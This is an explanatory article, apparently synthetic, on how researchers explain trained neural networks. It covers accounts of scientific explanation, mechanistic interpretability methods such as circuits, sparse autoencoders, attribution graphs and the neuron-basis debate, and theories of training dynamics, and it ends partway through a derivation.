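# How researchers explain the behaviour of trained AI systems: internal mechanisms, theories of learning and scaling predictions

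## What has to be explained, and what counts as explaining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, are set by an automatic procedure called training rather than by programmers. Training adjusts them step by step until the outputs come close to those in a collection of examples. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Their builders know exactly how they made them but usually cannot say how the finished network does what it does. Researchers try to explain this in several ways, and they disagree about which of these count as explanations. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about what a scientific explanation is, which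 philosophers have debated since the 1940s.

### How a network is specified

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ingredients that determine a deep learning system.

The architecture is the form of the calculation, written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the weights. In most networks the calculation is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The intermediate numbers for a particular input are the network's activations.

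The data are examples that each pair an input with a desired output. The task is a formula, the loss L(θ), that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over a large amount of text.

The learning rule changes the weights so that the loss falls. In its plainest form it reads

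θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here t is the step number, and the gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights.

A network with a single weight w illustrates the rule. Its output is w times the input, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves up to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Large networks are trained the same way, with millions or billions of weights updated at once. Their builders hope for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the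 training data. Generalisation is hardest on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from anything in the training set.

### Why full access is not enough

Anyone with a network's files can read every weight, record every activation and replay every step of training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write. They attribute the difficulty of explaining it to complexity, because simple ingredients together produce dynamics in which a vast number of quantities all affect one another.

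Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. They make a comparison with games. A player can avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules a player has collected, the remaining ones still matter. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that capable networks resemble Go, because the world they deal with is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. A system that copes with balloons, for example, has to store the facts that they are made of rubber or foil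 and that children and clowns hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should study how networks learn, because the rules of learning are short. Their argument assumes that an account of how a network works must also contain everything the network has learned. One can doubt this, since a person can describe how a library's catalogue works without reciting the books. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people might one day have an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks compactly, and even for writing good networks without training them.

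*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models wrote the weights of small networks that play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network written by OpenAI's Astra used only 4% of its available weights, and the one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 6%. A network that learned the game by a standard trial-and-error algorithm used nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny. The researchers then gave two AI agents the weights and architecture of Astra's network, along with the game's source code, and had them translate the network into ordinary Python code without running any part of it. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores while still playing well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network itself, also translated Astra's,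 and its code matched the network in every game state. This is only one small network for one game, and Astra had a plan in mind when writing it. Still, the trained network was just as open to inspection as the written one, so trained networks must be hard to read for some reason other than hidden parts.

### Four questions about one network

"Explaining a model's behaviour" can mean at least four different things. Take a language model that receives the text "47 + 36 =" and continues it with "83".

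Somebody may want to know why the model gave this output. This question is about a single event, and answering it means identifying which parts of the input mattered and through which activations they led to 83. The answer may be as simple as the model having reproduced this exact sum from its training text.

The question may instead be how the model can add at all. An answer has to cover sums that were not in the training data, and a good answer also identifies the sums on which the model's method fails.

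Why training produced this ability is another question. To answer it, researchers have to explain how the data, the architecture and the learning rule led to a network that adds, rather than one that memorised a table of sums and might have had a similar loss.

Finally, a company planning its next model, or a regulator worried about it, will ask what that model will do. For example, will it add eight-digit numbers if it has ten times as many weights as the current one? Will it have abilities that nobody has thought to test?

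Researchers who study the mind also distinguish between how an ability works and how it arose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with memory for particular events. Explaining how children develop this kind of memory requires tracing its causes over time, such as the development of certain brain regions and the way parents talk with their children, while explaining how people store such a memory requires breaking the capacity down into its working components.

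An answer to one of the four questions can leave the others open. Many algorithms can solve the same task, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, so knowing that training favoured correct sums does not reveal how the network computes them. A complete diagram of the adding machinery in one model does not predict how well a larger model will add, or explain why the model wrote 83 on this occasion if the sum came from memory. Much confusion in the field comes from treating such questions as one. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, criticises language-model research for mixing explanatory strategies without a clear account of how they differ, and sorts explanations along four axes. The neuroscientist David Marr long ago separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses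 and the hardware that runs it.

### Three accounts of explanation

Modern debate about explanation begins with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he required that the premises be true, that a description of the event follow from them logically, and that at least one premise be a law without which the derivation would fail. Suppose a slack airbed plumps up in the sun. Its expansion follows from the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, together with the facts that the air inside is a gas and that the sun heated it while the pressure hardly changed. For Hempel, this derivation explains the expansion because it shows that it was to be expected. Astronomers use an argument of the same form when they calculate where Mars will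 be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. On this account, explaining and predicting are nearly the same operation.

The account needs a way to tell laws from generalisations that are true by accident. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, that does not explain why one of them is bald. Philosophers have proposed many criteria for being a law, but none is generally accepted.

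From the 1990s the "new mechanists", a group that includes William Bechtel, Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, turned to biology, where strict laws are scarce. For them an explanation describes the causal mechanism that produces the outcome: the parts, what each part does and how they fit together. A car moves because fuel burns in cylinders, the burning gas drives pistons, and other parts pass that motion on to the wheels. A driver who knows only that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster knows a cause but not the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a medical example, in which a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery while its mechanism of action remains unknown. The organisation of the parts matters in a clock, which works only when they are in the right places, but it doesn't affect the mass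 of a sandpile, which is just the sum of the masses of its grains.

Mechanists and followers of Hempel disagree about the airbed example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science denies that the gas law explains why gases expand when heated, because the law only describes that regularity. Hempel's derivation does explain the behaviour of this airbed on this afternoon, but an explanation of why gases in general behave that way has to refer to moving molecules. Mechanists also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver regards the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because it included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecular machinery that moves them. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

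The third account, James Woodward's, bases explanation on what would happen if something were changed. *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022) uses a simple definition in which X causes Y if and only if it is possible to intervene to change X, and Y would change under some such intervention. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect Y only through X, as when a trial assigns patients to a drug at random. On this account, an explanation has to show how things would have gone under different conditions. Hooke's law, by which a spring's force grows in proportion to its stretch, explains the reading on a kitchen scale because it gives the force for many other stretches as well as the actual one. It does so only within limits, because a spring breaks if someone pulls it too far. Woodward uses "invariance" for the range of changes over which a relationship continues to hold, and the inverse-square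 law of gravity is far more invariant than Hooke's law.

This test also removes irrelevant premises. One can derive that a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant from the true generalisation that no man who takes them does. The derivation arguably meets all of Hempel's conditions, but it explains nothing, since he would not become pregnant without the pills either.

Neural networks suit Woodward's approach unusually well. A researcher can intervene on a network by setting any weight or activation to a new value, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Biologists seldom have such control over a living brain. All three accounts leave out the person who receives the explanation. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, argue that how good an explanation is also depends on what the listener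 already believes.

### Where prediction and explanation come apart

The best-known objection to Hempel's account of explanation uses the example of a flagpole. If the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the shadow on level ground is 10 metres long. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the shadow's length. Anyone can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, with equal certainty and from the same law, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. To explain that, one would need to know why the people who put it up chose that height.

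Woodward's definition correctly implies that the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse. If someone saws the pole down to 6 metres, the shadow shrinks to 6 metres. If someone puts up a barrier that keeps the sun off the pole, the shadow disappears but the pole stays the same height. Woodward concedes that this will not satisfy a reader who is puzzled by the direction of causation itself, because the idea of intervening is already causal.

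A falling barometer reading is a good sign of a coming storm but does not cause it. A drop in air pressure accounts for both, and pushing the needle down does not change the weather. A forecaster who relies on the barometer does well as long as its readings stay connected to the weather, but cannot tell from the reading alone whether that connection has failed.

So a good predictor need not explain. The converse, that a true explanation need not predict best, is less obvious, and statistics has a precise version of it. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. The two differ in what the fitted function stands for (a cause or a mere association), in where it comes from (theory or data), and in whether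 the researcher looks back at an existing hypothesis or forward to new cases. They also differ in which errors they try to avoid. For squared errors, the expected error on a new case is

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂).

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using a function of the wrong form, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating f̂ on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain try to remove bias so that the function matches the theory, while those who want to predict minimise the total error and will accept a false model if its lower variance reduces that total.

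Shmueli's example is an outcome that really does depend on two factors. Leaving out the second factor gives a wrong model, and this wrong model predicts better whenever

σ² > β₂²S,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ is the true strength of the second factor, and S measures how much that factor varies in the sample independently of the first. If the noise variance is 4, the strength 0.3 and S is 20, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the forecaster should drop a genuine cause. With ten times as much data of the same kind S is about 200, the right-hand side becomes 18, and the true model wins. Better prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model is truer, above all when data are few and noisy.

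Shmueli still considers prediction important. A predictive model sets a benchmark, and if a theory falls far short of it, researchers have more to discover. They can also see whether a prediction succeeds or fails, but they can never conclusively confirm an explanatory model.

Shmueli's distinction between explaining and predicting applies oddly to neural networks, because a trained network is itself a product of predictive modelling. The learning rule adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and nothing in it requires the inside of the network to match any theory of language or images. Explaining such a network means looking for causes inside something built to predict. Shmueli traces much of the gap between explaining and predicting to the fact that social scientists measure only stand-ins for what interests them, such as questionnaire answers for trust. This problem is smaller for neural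 networks, because researchers can measure weights and activations exactly, but they still need stand-ins for properties such as honesty.

### The approaches to neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network by finding the parts inside it and how they cause its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* limits the field's explanations to those that are causal, open to refutation and about what is really there in the model. Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory, modelled on physics, of how networks change during training. Theories of generalisation try to explain why networks do well on new inputs. One of them, singular learning theory, takes a Bayesian view and links what a network learns to the geometry of its loss near good solutions. Scaling laws are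 formulas, fitted to measurements, that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and computing power, and forecasters extend them to models that do not yet exist. Researchers deduce mechanistic estimates of a network's average behaviour from its weights, then check them against the average over a large sample of its outputs.

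## Explaining behaviour by the mechanisms inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hold that training leaves an algorithm in the weights. A network that correctly adds sums absent from its training data must follow some procedure that works for sums in general, and explaining how it adds means finding that procedure. In a 2021 passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read.

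Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the "Explanatory View" of neural networks, which holds that the reason for a network's answer lies in the internal steps that produced it. On the rival view, a network is an oracle, and the only reason to believe its answers is that earlier ones were right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do well on new inputs only if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and that a regularity can be stated more briefly than a list of every case. For example, one equation and a starting position give the whole course of an ideal pendulum. A network that has memorised random labels holds no such regularity. They accept that some trained networks rely on memorised answers or on bundles of faulty rules of thumb.

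### Four conditions on an explanation

An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability, on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. A chatbot also includes software that picks each word from the probabilities the network puts out, and that may pass part of the work to a calculator or a search engine. If a chatbot answers 83 because a calculator worked out 47 + 36, a mechanistic account can cover how the network came to call the calculator, but not how the calculator worked out the sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a real limit, since people deal with whole systems, and a group of AI agents may behave in ways that no single network accounts for.

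An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. "The model wants to please the user" may predict many replies without corresponding to any part of the model, which would make it a convenient fiction instead. The condition is hard to apply because researchers can't see a feature directly, as they can a weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit and then discover.

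A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every causal step from input to output. This excludes explanations that cite only a correlation (such as the one between temperature and ice-cream sales), a purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) or a general law. A falsifiable explanation must yield predictions that could turn out wrong. In practice, these predictions concern interventions, such as what the network will output after a researcher sets a given activation to zero.

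Different algorithms can return the same sums, so an explanation can match a model's outputs without correctly describing how the model computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate results also match. Formally, an explanation E predicts an intermediate result sᵢ at each layer i, and E is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches the model's activations xᵢ at that layer.

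Explaining a network by its internal mechanisms assumes that people could understand its algorithm if they found it. A network might instead rely on "alien concepts", which affect its outputs but which nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand these systems the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and they say that a convincing case against the weak form should make researchers reconsider the field.

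### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both appear to meet the four conditions and still contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model's performance on the same task. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, taken from several schools in the philosophy of science, including Hempel's.

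Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when they built it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank it among the most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. They borrow the last idea from the physicist David Deutsch and define it with the quantity

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

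where k(E) measures how complex the explanation is. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit raises this number. Suppose someone claims that a network adds by carrying digits, and it then gets 58 + 67 wrong. Adding "except when the last digits are 8 and 7" rescues the accuracy on that one sum at the price of a longer explanation. If patches of this kind keep improving the score, the original explanation was a poor one.

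Simplicity is harder to measure. It can be measured by the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and which of two explanations is simpler can depend on the measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that account for many observations together or appeal to general laws about networks. They find both qualities rare in the field.

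### One circuit, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the standard worked example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, like nearly all language models since. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back in. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and contains the neurons. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit.

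The researchers first chose a behaviour. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, describes it as useful because the right answer is a single token, researchers can vary names, places and sentence patterns in a controlled way, and the model sometimes fails. GPT-2 small answered correctly on 79.7% of prompts in that study. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

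Researchers next look for features, the properties of the input that the activations represent. A useful one here would be "this name has already appeared". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an activation pattern represents a property only if the pattern correlates with the property, removing that information makes the model do worse at its task, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong makes the model err as though the property were present.

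Activation patching tests such claims, and it also shows where in the network to look. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on an altered prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". During this second run the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved value and lets the model finish. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the original prompt, −3 on the altered one and 0 after the patch. The patch has then restored

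(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5,

or half of the behaviour, so the overwritten part carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating this for each head at each position gives a map of the parts that matter. Patching the connection between two heads shows which one supplies the other.

Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, either directly or with the help of heads that track what came before a repeated word. S-inhibition heads pass this signal on to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the other name and copy it to the output. In effect, the circuit lists the names, removes the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. The last two classes fit this algorithm less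 neatly. One works against the right answer, and the other contains backup name movers that take over when researchers disable the main ones.

To test the circuit, the researchers removed all the heads outside it by replacing their activations with averages over other sentences. They used three criteria, where F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It is complete if F(C∖K) stays close to F(M∖K) for every set of heads K removed from both. It is minimal if, for each of its heads, there is some set of other heads K such that removing that head from C∖K changes F a lot.

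The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the behaviour. The full model's difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit's makes it about 22 times as likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The circuit is precise enough for a sketch of how the model finds the name, but may not be enough to guarantee that the model never picks the wrong one, because errors might come from the missing 13%. Wang and colleagues wrote that their own tests pointed to remaining gaps.

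Circuits do well on the accuracy and falsifiability criteria in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list, but badly on unification. Each circuit covers a single narrow task, and researchers have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, are a partial exception because they appear in many tasks, including this one.

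### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, so naming 26 heads still leaves much inside each one unexplained. A neuron is a smaller unit that computes a single activation, but Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

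The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. For example, two neurons can represent five concepts. Their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the network can assign each concept an arrow of length 1, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer measures how far the point lies along that concept's arrow. If only concept 1 is present, the reading is 1 for that concept, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold a little above 0.31 picks out the right concept. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together, each reads only 0.19 and falls below the threshold, while concept 2, which is absent, reads 0.62 and is above it. The scheme therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that they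 seldom occur together. In a large network with thousands of directions, the overlaps can be much smaller.

Superposition is one hypothesis about why neurons look polysemantic, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible reasons. For example, a network can represent two concepts as perpendicular directions, without superposition, but those directions can lie diagonally to two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts.

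Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to recover the hidden features. It takes a list of activations x, perhaps 768 numbers long, and turns it into a much longer list f, perhaps 25,000 long, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

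|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, and a researcher or another AI model names the corresponding feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied an autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found neurons there that respond to curves at particular angles, but had found none for some angles. The autoencoder found curve detectors for some of the missing angles. It also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

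Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method assumes features are sparse and correspond to straight directions. Researchers also choose the size of the feature list, and they tend to enlarge it without a clear reason. Some of the resulting features barely affect the model's outputs, which makes them free parameters of the explanation. Measuring an explanation by its length in bits, instead of by its number of active features, helps determine the right size. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's account from September 2026, describes how enthusiasm faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different feature lists from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. The features also did worse than hoped on practical tasks.

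### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how one affects another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced these connections for individual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers first built a replacement model with sparse features in place of neurons. For each prompt, they fixed where the attention heads attend and added back the replacement model's errors, so that its output matched the original's. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. This lets the researchers calculate each contribution, delete the negligible ones and draw the rest as an attribution graph running from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

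In their best-known example, a sentence asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completes it with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also shows a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

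The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. One reason the figure isn't higher is that the method holds fixed where the heads attend. A graph therefore cannot explain behaviour that depends on why a head attended to one word and ignored another, as the indirect-object circuit does. Even *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an enthusiastic newsletter guide to the work, calls the resulting view inside Claude "partial".

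### Training networks to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on that task below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss on their training text.

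One task was to close a quoted string with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The circuit still worked after the researchers deleted all connections outside it. A reader can check an explanation this small by hand, but not one with 26 heads.

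At a given size, sparser weights make a model easier to read but worse at its task, although larger models reduce the trade-off. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Their networks are also specially made, so a circuit found in one is at most a clue to what an ordinary model does.

### The dispute over neurons

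In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are readable after all, which would mean researchers need neither a second network nor a specially trained one. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron and now thinks the field misread that neuron. It responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it.

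Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns as it develops during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes another example, a neuron that fired on "pr" and on seemingly random strings from web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded.

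The strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. This is evidence against superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated things. Instead, neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

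Other results on image models suggest the opposite. Gorton found curve detectors in InceptionV1's early layers that were not apparent in individual neurons, whereas the problems Cammarata attributes to the old architecture are mainly in the late ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the main directions in which the activations vary. AlexNet is also old, so this result does not show whether the same is true of modern designs.

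Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main function. (A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations count as two poles.) Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and standards, as *I Can See Everything* also notes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, though the standard has changed along with the tools. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one examines and on what counts as one thing.

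*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested the idea more formally on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%, so neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to tell text that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations guessed from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have undone. The guesses covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

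Before Goodfire's work, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and had traced circuits directly on neurons. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what a neuron contributes when it fires rather than what makes it fire. Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap worked out which words each contribution promotes. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Each fact seems to be spread over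 many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

In one of their examples, a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output the word "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron has two meanings if judged by the inputs that activate it, but only one if judged by its effect on the output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that the same unit can pass one and fail another. Shone and Dunlap's 1% and the older findings of widespread polysemanticity can therefore both be correct.

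Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He worries more that explanations of individual neurons may be incomplete. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might look harmless on its own, yet form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata expects understanding to build on itself, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He also thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. The published tests don't settle the disagreement, because they examine neurons one at a time or average over ordinary text, while Nanda is worried about rare combinations.

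## Explaining behaviour by the dynamics of training

Explanations based on circuits and neurons describe a network after training has finished. Other researchers start from the training itself, because it produces everything in the finished network by applying one known rule repeatedly. Simon and colleagues set out a programme for this approach in April 2026, arguing that a theory of deep learning should derive the properties of networks from the equations of training, and that researchers should judge it by whether its numerical predictions match experiments.

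Simon and colleagues want to calculate aggregate properties of training, such as the loss after a given number of steps or the order in which a network picks up the patterns in its data. They do not expect to follow each weight, just as a physicist can explain the pressure in a tyre without following each molecule. They think a theory that left nothing out would be too detailed to be useful. The name "learning mechanics" comes from the same analogy with physics. Mechanics studies how forces move objects through space, and in training the gradient moves a network through the space of its possible weights.

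Among other things, they require the theory to be fundamental. Researchers may assume things about the weights for a while, but somebody must eventually derive those assumptions from the learning rule. The theory should also yield definite numbers that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and it should be "humble", with its limits taught alongside its results, as physicists teach where their laws break down. The explanation they want is close to Hempel's idea of explanation as derivation from a law. Hempel's followers had trouble telling real laws from accidental regularities, but that problem doesn't arise for the learning rule, because engineers chose it and the computer carries it out.

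Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become easier to describe as their size tends to infinity. Simple laws connect some bulk measurements, such as loss and model size. Theorists have also worked out the effects of several hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose by hand, such as the learning rate. Finally, networks built in different ways often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. The evidence that networks are also alike internally is weaker, because it depends on which measure of similarity a researcher picks.

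### A network whose learning can be solved

The best-known exact solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013). *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* studies deep linear networks, which leave out the non-linear step in each layer. With two layers of weights, the output is W₂W₁x. Because W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns, since the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

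The training data contain patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In a table of living things and their properties, one strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength s, which measures how much it contributes to the correlation between inputs and outputs. (Mathematicians find the patterns by singular value decomposition.) Let p be the weight that carries a pattern into the hidden layer and q the weight that carries it out again. The network's version of the pattern then has strength a = pq, and the learning rule gives

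τ dp/dt = q(s − pq), τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule of calculus turns the two equations into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

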